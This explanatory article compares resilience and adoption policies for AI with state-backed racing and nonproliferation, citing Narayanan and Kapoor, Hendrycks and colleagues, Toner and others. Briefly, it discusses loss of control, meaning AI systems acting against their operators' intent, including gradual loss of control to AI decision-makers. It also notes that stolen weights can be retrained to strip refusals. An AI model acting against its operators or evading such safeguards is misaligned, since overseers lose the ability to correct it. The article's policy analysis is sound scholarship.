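# Resilience and adoption policies as alternatives to racing for AI supremacy

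## What is proposed in place of a race for the most powerful AI?

Resilience and adoption policies are a loose group of proposals for how governments should respond to artificial intelligence (AI). Resilience policies would make power grids, hospitals, elections and public agencies better able to absorb harm from AI and recover from it. Adoption policies would help firms, agencies and households put AI to ordinary use. Their proponents offer them as a less drastic alternative to both a state-backed race to build the most advanced AI before a rival country does and tight limits on who may have such AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Arvind Narayanan based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, summarizes the policy advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton University, have given the agenda its fullest statement.

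### The race and the policies that follow from it

The case for racing rests on the claim that the first country to build transformative AI would gain an advantage its rivals could not make up. Transformative AI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how it could give a country such an advantage. In the economy, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) would do the work of skilled employees, so a country's power would come to depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. In war, AI that speeds up research would also speed up weapons development. A state might acquire a cyberweapon able to wreck a rival's infrastructure even while the rival's nuclear deterrent remained intact.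 Or it might learn to locate the submarines and mobile launchers the rival needs to retaliate, which would undo the deterrent and could give the state what they call a "strategic monopoly" on power. This is conjecture about systems nobody has built, but anyone who accepts it will consider even a short lead very valuable.

Politicians have mostly made the case by analogy. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that within days of a model release by the Chinese startup DeepSeek in January 2025, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer was speaking of AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. The language has not faded. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), President Trump called the United States the world leader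 in superintelligence and opposed any global regulation that might hold it back. (Hendrycks and colleagues use "superintelligence" more strictly, for AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.)

One policy that follows is a crash program, a concentrated, state-backed effort to build the most powerful AI first. The top item in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Recommendations* to Congress, reported by The Washington Times (2024) that November, is a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The program would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defines as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and a defense-procurement rating that would give the project national priority.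 The White House has since linked its own Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project. The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison in his Caixin column *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", 2026), arguing that it gives a sanitized picture of the present danger.

The other policy is nonproliferation, which covers any attempt to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include licenses to build or distribute it, export controls on advanced chips, and bans on releasing models for anyone to download. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track high-end chips, developers to guard their models against theft, and technical safeguards to stop customers from using AI in attacks. They aim these measures at terrorists and small pariah states. Although they believe superintelligence would be decisive, they do not call for a crash program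 to build it. They expect that a state openly seeking dominance would provoke sabotage of its data centers, and they want to keep that threat credible as a deterrent.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the premise of the race. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they expect its large effects to arrive over decades. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe present AI, forecast its future and advise how to treat it.

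Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI may prove transformative on the scale of electricity. Normal technologies can also be unpredictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note that AI companions took most observers by surprise, while the wave of AI election manipulation that many had forecast did not arrive. They treat this as a reason for governments to get better at reacting, since governments cannot count on predicting developments.

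The expectation of slow change rests on a distinction between four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the broader process by which use spreads, often with changes to workplaces, habits and laws. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed in productivity statistics. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their plants around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers. If AI follows a similar course, a country gains little by inventing the best model a few months ahead of its rival, because the benefits depend on how its firms and agencies then put AI to use.

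The essay applies the same reasoning to safety. It argues that a country that deploys unsafe AI suffers most of the resulting accidents itself, so countries have no straightforward reason to compete in recklessness. Its analogy is nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never had an arms race. The essay acknowledges that it leaves out military AI. This is a large gap because the case for a decisive lead is to a great extent a military one, so the essay answers the economic half of the race framing far better than the military half.

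Slow diffusion is not reassuring about attackers, either. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organizational change. Their position on such risks depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much governments invest in shifting that balance toward defenders. The safety argument is therefore separate from the economic one, and a reader can accept that AI will transform the labor market slowly while still doubting that society can cope with AI-assisted attacks.

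A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and its developer usually keeps it on its own servers and sells access. An open-weight model has trained parameters ("weights") that anyone can download, run and modify, and its developer cannot withdraw it after release. As of May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most.

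Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance by attacking a power grid. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intent in a way they cannot stop or reverse. The threat of prison may deter a hacker but not an AI system acting on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless expect many of the same defenses, such as hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity, to work against both. They call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is.

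### The four groups of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, a definition they take from Marchant and Stevens, who write about the governance of emerging technologies. A resilient society prepares in advance so that a shock does less damage. The shock might be an attack, an accident, or a sudden spread of capability, as when someone steals a company's model. Resilience then means both preventing the shock from causing harm and limiting any harm that does occur. Narayanan and Kapoor describe four groups of measures that could make a society more resilient.

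*Broad societal resilience* means protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and equitable labor markets. Little of this work is specific to AI, and modern societies face other shocks too, so it would be useful even if AI fell short of expectations. But the goal is so broad that it is hard to say how much stronger the press or the labor market would have to be for a country to count as ready.

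Narayanan and Kapoor list several prerequisites for defense and policymaking: research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise inside government, international cooperation, public AI literacy, and more trust within an AI community they regard as badly split. These measures would help officials know which defenses to buy or require, though few would stop an attack directly. They would be useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about where AI is heading.

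The measures that would help however AI develops are more concrete. They include early warning systems, defenses against risks already identified, a duty to report adverse events, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also include incentives for defenders to adopt AI. Google, for example, has built language models into its fuzzing tools, which feed a program many unusual inputs to find out where it breaks. This has let Google find flaws in open-source software that attackers might otherwise have found first.

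Narayanan and Kapoor propose several measures that would help if AI is a normal technology. They would promote competition, including through open model releases, and make AI widely available for defense. They would also spread authority over many regulators, ideally with some competition among them, an arrangement they call polycentricity. These measures are meant to avoid dependence on any single company, model or agency, whose failure would affect everyone. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the same measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Each additional holder of a very capable model is another place where control might fail.

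They describe the other three groups as "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on them. For the conditional group, they recommend caution and a readiness to change course if AI's trajectory changes. This leaves a tension in the essay, because one of their principles for policy under uncertainty is robustness, which favors measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove false. By their own account, open releases may not meet that standard. Their support for such releases must therefore rest on a judgment that uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely, and on the harms they see in the alternative, namely concentrated power and a market with few suppliers.

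Similar policies can fall into different groups. Encouraging defenders to adopt AI counts as safe in any future, while ensuring that AI is widely available for defense counts as conditional. The most likely explanation is that a government can pay for a water utility to use a model that stays on the developer's servers, whereas wide availability tends to mean releasing the model itself.

The agenda also includes adoption and regulation by sector, which fall outside the four groups. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think the benefits of AI will arrive by themselves, and they want governments to invest in things that become more valuable as automation spreads, such as worker training, open government data and a reliable electricity grid. On regulation, they compare corporate races to cut corners on AI safety with earlier races in the steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries, which regulators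 ended by making companies bear the costs of their own poor safety. They expect each industry's regulators to do the same with AI.

### Who else argues for it, and on what premises

Some people who expect a very different future make some of the same proposals. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner takes seriously the possibility of very rapid progress and agrees with advocates of nonproliferation that sufficiently advanced AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks. She disagrees with their remedy because a capability that is expensive when it first appears soon becomes cheap. She argues that governments should instead prepare defenses during the "adaptation buffer", the time between learning that a dangerous capability is coming and that capability becoming widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor think society has decades to adjust to AI's economic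 effects, but Toner wants urgent work because the time may be short. If several crises arrived together within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She says her argument does not cover loss of control.

The two positions differ on open models. Toner values the fact that developers now keep new frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later, because the delay lengthens the buffer. Narayanan and Kapoor want to promote open releases, but they do not reject every restriction. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call American chip export controls a modest intervention and accept that limits on access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

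Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) are less inclined than Toner to treat resilience and restriction as rivals. Their paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, distinguishes measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who gets them from measures that reduce the damage once those are settled. They compare the first to cutting carbon emissions and the second to building flood defenses, and they want both. Unlike Toner, they also apply adaptation to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, one of their worked examples.

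Jeffrey Ding, who studies national power and which countries gain from new technologies, argues in a comment in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* that the United States should concentrate on diffusion, the wide adoption of AI, rather than on winning a race to AGI. He says people around him have been predicting AGI within two years since 2017, though he grants that forecasting technology is very difficult. His reasons for favoring wide adoption would hold even if AI posed no danger.

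Some planners who accept the race also want much of the agenda. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a strategy from the research organization RAND for securing American geopolitical advantage on an uncertain path to superintelligence. RAND's recommendations include AI literacy, regulatory expertise, crisis plans and preparing society for disruption, most of which would fit in Narayanan and Kapoor's first three groups. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect successful adoption to be a determining factor in national strength. This overlap is some evidence that the shared measures do not depend on one view of the future, but it does not support open releases or dividing authority among many regulators, which were conditional from the start.

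Narayanan has also recently put a condition on the framework. In September 2025, he and Kapoor held that it would apply even if AI began to improve itself. But in a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends it as correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November 2026, even Liu and Widder, who question how real the race is, wrote of rapid advances in what AI models can do.

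## Why prefer resilience to restricting who can have powerful AI?

### The case for restriction

A threat of retaliation may restrain a rival government, but terrorists are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit what terrorists can do. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. AI could give a similar group step-by-step guidance on designing a pathogen, finding the materials and spreading it.

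Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely if it favors defenders, and restrict it if it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put biology and critical infrastructure in the second group. A pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Operators of power and water systems often leave software unpatched for years, sometimes because they cannot stop the machinery or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Using AI to find flaws faster does little to help operators who cannot install the fixes.

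Their plan has three parts:

- *Compute security* means knowing where every advanced AI chip is. Sellers would need a license naming the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its own position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, and shut down if someone had moved it to a forbidden country.
- *Information security* means protecting model weights and research ideas from thieves and disloyal employees. The standard is a well-funded terrorist group. Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out the best state spies is implausible and that trying would drive away foreign researchers whom American companies need.
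- *AI security* covers the models that companies offer to the public. Developers would train them to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who need sensitive help.

They also suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, because nobody can take such a release back. They do not expect any single measure to work perfectly, and they say nonproliferation is not a permanent solution to misuse, but it would give governments time to harden infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. This proposal is much more modest than the permanent lockdown that its critics often attack.

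### Why a given capability is hard to contain

Toner thinks the plan aims at the wrong kind of target. A policy with a *frontier target* concerns the most capable systems of the day, whatever they can do. Training them takes ever more computing power, so few organizations can do it and a government can watch those few. A policy with a *fixed-capability target* concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid. Once one system has reached that level, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack.

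Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could monitor large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology never developed this way, but she thinks AI is.

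How soon the controls would fail depends on how fast costs fall. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years for a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, gave a gap of a few months. The estimates differ partly because Toner is describing the time until a capability runs on cheap hardware, while Narayanan and Kapoor are describing the time until the public can download a comparable model or pay to use one. A downloaded model may still need expensive machines.

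Neither estimate measures how fast the price falls, and a modest difference in that rate greatly changes how long a restriction lasts. Suppose that matching a dangerous capability costs $100 million at first, and that a restriction stops working once the cost reaches $100,000. The restriction lasts three years if the cost falls tenfold each year, and a little over six if it falls threefold. Toner is right that it fails in both cases, but six years would be long enough to replace a lot of old hospital software.

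Toner's argument is strongest against a restriction meant to last indefinitely, which is how she reads Hendrycks and colleagues, though their own remark about buying time fits that reading poorly. She also reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want a delay of a year or two, and that they worry about losing control of AI at least as much as about terrorists. She has little objection to such a delay. She also accepts that export controls could reduce the number of organizations able to train frontier models, since training one may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, although they would not affect someone with eight chips in a basement.

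### Is there a bottleneck?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison with uranium more completely. Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They write that it was enforceable to a degree because a nuclear weapon depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to do without. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck in AI, where the core techniques are well known and rival states can match frontier capabilities within months.

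This understates the importance of chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and inspectors can count them, unlike algorithms. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses showing a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its score on standard tests. Chips also limit how widely someone can use a model after obtaining it. A group that wanted thousands of AI agents to attack many networks at once would need a lot of hardware.

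Chips are still only a partial bottleneck. A group seeking advice on one pathogen might need to run only a single copy of a model, so chip controls offer the least protection against biological misuse, the threat that worries Hendrycks and colleagues most. Model weights, unlike enriched uranium, can also be downloaded. Once a developer has published them, other people can skip the expensive training stage.

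Hendrycks and colleagues are not trying to keep powerful AI from China, so how quickly rival states catch up matters less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Catching up does matter if a company in one of those states publishes a dangerous model, because terrorists anywhere could then use it. The plan therefore needs an agreement among all the countries able to build such models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect self-interest to produce one, and they point to the American program that helped contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet collapse. However, that program dealt with physical stockpiles, whereas model weights are files that a single defector could publish worldwide.

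### Single points of failure

Restriction could also make a society more fragile. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limiting who may build powerful AI would reduce competition and leave many products running on the same few models. An attacker who found a flaw in one model could then exploit it in all those products, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety work requires. A government that counted on restriction might also neglect its other defenses, so an eventual leak would do more damage.

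The many layers in Hendrycks and colleagues' plan are meant to make up for each other's weaknesses, but they are not independent. Someone who steals a model's weights and publishes them defeats information security and also removes the filters and customer checks, which work only while the model stays on the company's servers. Anyone with the weights can try to retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Controls on chips would then be the only layer left.

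The worry about market concentration is harder to assess. The rising cost of training frontier models already keeps most firms out. A ban that covered only models with an expert virologist's abilities might leave most of the market alone, whereas requiring a license for every powerful model would probably favor large companies that can afford to comply. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves doubt that traditional licensing suits a field where best practice can change every year. They suggest making developers presumptively liable for part of the damage when someone uses their AI to cause significant harm.

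### Can a model recognize misuse?

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to safeguards inside the model because the harm in a request often depends on facts the model does not have. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal someone's password. The attacker may use AI to collect personal details from social media, choose a target and write a persuasive message. Each task is harmless by itself, and a model asked to write the message cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. A safeguard strict enough to prevent the fraud would also block the marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defenses at the point of attack, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training, though they accept that safeguards in the model make misuse somewhat harder for casual offenders.

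Phishing is a favorable example for Narayanan and Kapoor because a phishing message looks just like an ordinary one. Fewer people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily. Those who do can identify themselves, and the customer checks in *Superintelligence Strategy* would give the AI company some of the context its model lacks. The company could also cut off an account that kept trying to get around the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor call safeguards extremely brittle, while Hendrycks and colleagues cite systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. Safeguards that strong would stop most amateurs, but perhaps not a patient group that had automated its attempts.

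In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to choose between the two kinds of defense. They divide misuse into three stages. A malicious person gains access to a capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces the consequences while victims seek a remedy. Measures that limit access tend to be blunt. For instance, a model that refuses to write anything about violence is useless to many novelists. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer to intervene at the later stages where possible. They think limits on access are most justified when the harm would be especially severe, when later defenses work poorly alone, and when the limits can spare legitimate users.

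By that standard, the case for restriction is weak for phishing and much stronger for an engineered pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that later defenses against a pandemic are weak. In their 2026 essay, they point out that an attacker must also obtain materials, get access to specialized equipment and apply hands-on skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker has used AI. The disagreement about biology is therefore largely about how reliable that screening could become, and screening is also a form of restriction, though on materials rather than AI.

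### Deciding without probabilities

Someone could try to settle this by calculation. The usual method is to multiply the value of each of a policy's possible outcomes by its probability, add up the results, and choose the policy with the highest total.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for catastrophic AI risk. A car insurer can estimate probabilities from past accidents, and a poker player can derive them from the rules of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful set of past cases and no precise model for AI, so forecasts amount to personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of each policy are just as uncertain, and a restriction meant to reduce risk might increase it. People also disagree about values, such as how much worse extinction is than a disaster that leaves survivors. In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable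 to inform policy*, they acknowledge that by the time concrete evidence of such a risk arrives, it may be too late to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose two tests in place of the calculation. The first is robustness, which means that a policy should do no harm if its assumptions fail. The second is that governments should try to avoid restrictions on freedom that people can reasonably reject. It comes from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs. Funding a vaccine program because AI might help terrorists passes easily, since nobody loses any freedom if the fear proves unfounded, but requiring a license to develop a model does not. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains much of the opposition to California's AI safety bill, which came from scholars as well as self-interested companies.

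These tests help find policies that almost everyone can support, but few policies are harmless under every assumption, so policymakers still need to weigh probabilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make current arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Open releases could be very harmful in that future, so Narayanan and Kapoor's support for them depends on a judgment about how likely it is, though they give no number.

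Even a rough estimate of probability can sometimes be enough to decide whether a restriction is worthwhile. Suppose a restriction would cost society $10 billion and the catastrophe it guards against would cost $10 trillion. The restriction is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. If every serious estimate of that reduction is between 0.5 and 5 points, the restriction is worth its cost even though forecasters disagree. If the estimates fall on both sides of 0.1, they don't settle the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the two dollar figures are as uncertain as the probability. But that uncertainty applies equally to their own claim that most nonproliferation measures make AI risks worse in the long run, which is also a forecast that isn't based on a set of past cases.

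Under the test of reasonable rejection, a company may reasonably object to a ban on releasing its model, but its neighbors may also reasonably object to the danger if the model helps people make pathogens. Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to the company's objection because it is against the state, whose use of force needs special justification. Many people share that view, but it is one of the contested values the test was supposed to avoid relying on.

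### Four ways to govern a new technology

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on two legal scholars in choosing resilience. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, compare four approaches to governing technologies such as gene editing, nanotechnology and AI. Two work before any harm has occurred and two mainly afterwards.

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Estimate the risks from scientific data, then reduce them to an acceptable level | New technologies offer little data, and the choice of assumptions can change the result enormously |
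| Precaution | Delay or restrict a technology until its developer has shown it to be safe | Regulators may ignore the benefits lost by waiting, and often lack a clear rule for when to act or stop |
| Liability | Make those responsible pay for the harm they cause | Causes can be hard to prove, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work |
| Resilience | Let people try the technology, watch for harm, and be ready to limit it and recover | Recovery may be impossible when the harm is irreversible |

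Risk analysis can go badly wrong even with familiar substances. Marchant and Stevens cite estimates of the danger from dioxins and related chemicals that differed by a factor of 1,600, even though they were based on the same experiments. With a new technology, nobody will have thought to estimate some of the dangers. Resilience does not require officials to predict which harm will occur, but they must still prepare in advance. They can adopt procedures, such as monitoring products after release or requiring periodic review of the rules, and set up ways to limit damage, such as stockpiles and backup systems.

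Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Marchant and Stevens to support the view that approaches applied before harm occurs suit AI poorly. But Marchant and Stevens advise governments to mix all four approaches according to the context and the stakes. According to a summary from the ASU College of Law, where both work, they think resilience should not entirely replace risk analysis and precaution. They say the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. A pandemic started with AI's help would be serious and irreversible. They list product recalls and kill switches among the tools of resilience, but a developer cannot use either on a model whose weights the public has already downloaded.

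### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best things he had read on the subject and agreed that the economic evidence so far mostly fits it. Unemployment in the United States was still under 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. He was much less reassured about safety. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply for the Knight Institute, he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee, and that this could justify "extraordinary" regulation, including limits on what companies may sell.

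Thompson does not say exactly which limits he has in mind, so Narayanan and Kapoor supply their own account of what makes an intervention extraordinary. They give three marks:

1. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect and have not yet seen. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative exists.
2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
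3. It bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure need not have all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification must be. Narayanan and Kapoor count voluntary testing before a model's release among the milder measures. They also include chip export controls, since countries routinely restrict sensitive exports. But they expect governments to go further. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to control open-weight models and even paid access to capable models on their developers' servers. It would probably end up deciding which AI research and products anyone could share. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop.

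Hendrycks and colleagues had already given a partial answer by proposing to ban the release of expert-level virologist models. A ban passed by a legislature after open debate would lack the third mark. The first two marks also fit some resilience measures. A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their customers guards against an attack that may never come, and it burdens companies and scientists who have done nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor support such screening, so their disagreement with the advocates of restriction is over how much legitimate activity each measure would disrupt. DNA screening affects one industry, while a license for powerful AI could affect nearly all of them.

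Their main historical warning concerns encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. The American government feared that encryption would hide criminals from the police. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a "backdoor" that would let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. In a related case, Senator Dianne Feinstein responded to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing with a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to describe bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

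The encryption case shows that a government can badly underestimate the benefits of a technology it fears. It is weaker evidence about AI that could help cause a mass-casualty attack, because encryption mainly protects its users, and although it may conceal a crime, it does not supply the weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention that Americans accepted a large expansion of federal surveillance after terrorists took up dynamite. Past practice therefore supports both restraint and intervention, and which one suits a particular AI capability depends on whether it is more like encryption or dynamite.

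Narayanan and Kapoor see a closer precedent in the software that security researchers use to find flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor recall a painful adjustment, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they think government action might have reduced the damage. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Their position is close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who accept that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser can be fairly resilient and worry mainly about infrastructure that nobody updates.

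### What a few months are worth

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if restriction can delay wider access to powerful AI by only a few months, governments should put most of their effort into resilience. That follows if restriction and resilience compete for the same money and political attention. A few months can still be useful, since a browser maker can fix a serious flaw and send the update to its users in that time. A hospital running old equipment may need years to replace it, so the same delay would do little for its patients unless someone had already paid for the replacement.

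Short restrictions also avoid much of Toner's objection. Controls become invasive as a capability gets cheaper and more people can reproduce it. In the first months after a frontier developer reaches a new capability, only a few organizations have it, so asking them to wait does not require surveillance of everyone who owns a gaming computer. If developers briefly held back each dangerous capability, defenders would get a head start every time without any restriction having to be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument, saying that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

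The case for a delay is stronger where defenses are weak. Marchant and Stevens say that a country with a sound resilience system may need less precaution, which implies that a country without one may need more. Narayanan and Kapoor say the United States has invested far too little in resilience, partly because the federal government is bad at this kind of work. They treat that as a reason to improve the government, but until the government improves, it is also a reason to delay the spread of the most dangerous capabilities for as long as modest measures can.

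## What makes a society better able to withstand harm from AI?

### From a capability to a disaster

Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments choose which resilience measures to fund by tracing the steps from an AI capability to a disaster and asking where someone could interrupt them. First a developer creates the capability, and then it becomes available to users. A user then does something potentially harmful with it, such as searching a power company's software for flaws. If the search succeeds, the attacker causes the initial harm by shutting down part of the grid. Wider damage follows when hospitals lose electricity and patients die.

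Export controls, licenses and safeguards inside models act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the rest, and it takes three forms. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use less likely, either by denying attackers something they need or by threatening to punish them. *Defense* makes the attempt less likely to succeed, as when the power company fixes the flaw first. *Remedy* limits the damage after an attempt has succeeded, as a hospital's backup generator does. Bernardi and colleagues apply the method to three threats:

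| Threat | Avoidance | Defense | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked media in an election | Make interference a crime; have social media users prove they are human | Label where images and video came from; teach voters to check them | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the election |
| Terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure | Agree with other countries to prosecute attackers; detect intruders early | Patch flaws; share warnings among operators | Keep backup systems; practice restarting the grid; compensate victims |
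| Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions until the systems have proved trustworthy | Require human approval; audit decisions; protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful AI systems from their roles; pool incident reports |

They offer these as illustrations and do not claim that any would work. Some have precedents; Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections. The method fits gradual loss of control least well, because removing a harmful AI system from its role requires people who still have the power to remove it, and under this threat they may not. Under defense, they also list research to make AI systems act as people wish, although this changes the systems themselves and their definition of adaptation takes the systems as given.

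No list of measures stays adequate for long, so Bernardi and colleagues describe a repeating cycle in which officials assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep doing this. A country with a large vaccine stockpile would not be resilient in this sense if its officials failed to notice that the threat had changed.

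The cycle also has to be fast enough. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. If a dangerous AI capability becomes widely available in two years and a hospital system takes five to replace its software, the hospitals will be exposed for three years, however good their plan is. Starting early helps. For example, two US government research agencies, DARPA for defense and ARPA-H for health, funded work to harden infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread.

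### Measuring resilience

Officials need a way to tell whether their country is becoming more resilient. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes three groups of indicators. *Vulnerability* covers conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services. *Coping capacity* covers resources for use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists. Assessors could draw on public statistics or send questionnaires to officials and experts.

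Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework only on Australia, and only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. They considered adding loss of control but thought the necessary definitions were too undeveloped. They gave Australia no overall score. Without a standard of adequate resilience, or comparable figures for other countries, they could not say whether its defenses were good enough.

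Some of the Australian indicators conflict. One international index puts the country in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15 percent of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. The entry on planning for chemical and biological emergencies includes a B minus from "Claude", apparently the AI model. The exercise was more useful for finding specific gaps. For example, Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and it had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 among wealthy countries.

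In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. They searched 21 public Microsoft documents for evidence on 16 indicators. Coverage was strongest where resilience coincided with Microsoft's product strategy, as with security software, and weaker on emergency shutdown, help for people harmed, and public disclosure of incidents. Public documents cannot show whether a company does what it describes, or what it does but leaves undisclosed.

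Simons and colleagues suggest that future researchers check whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or milder incidents. Nobody has yet checked this for companies or countries, so a good result shows that a company or country has prepared, but not that its preparations will work.

### Biological attack: controlling DNA and materials

The threat of biological attack is the strongest argument for restricting AI, so it is a hard test of resilience policies. An attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information, so governments can start by controlling access to the materials.

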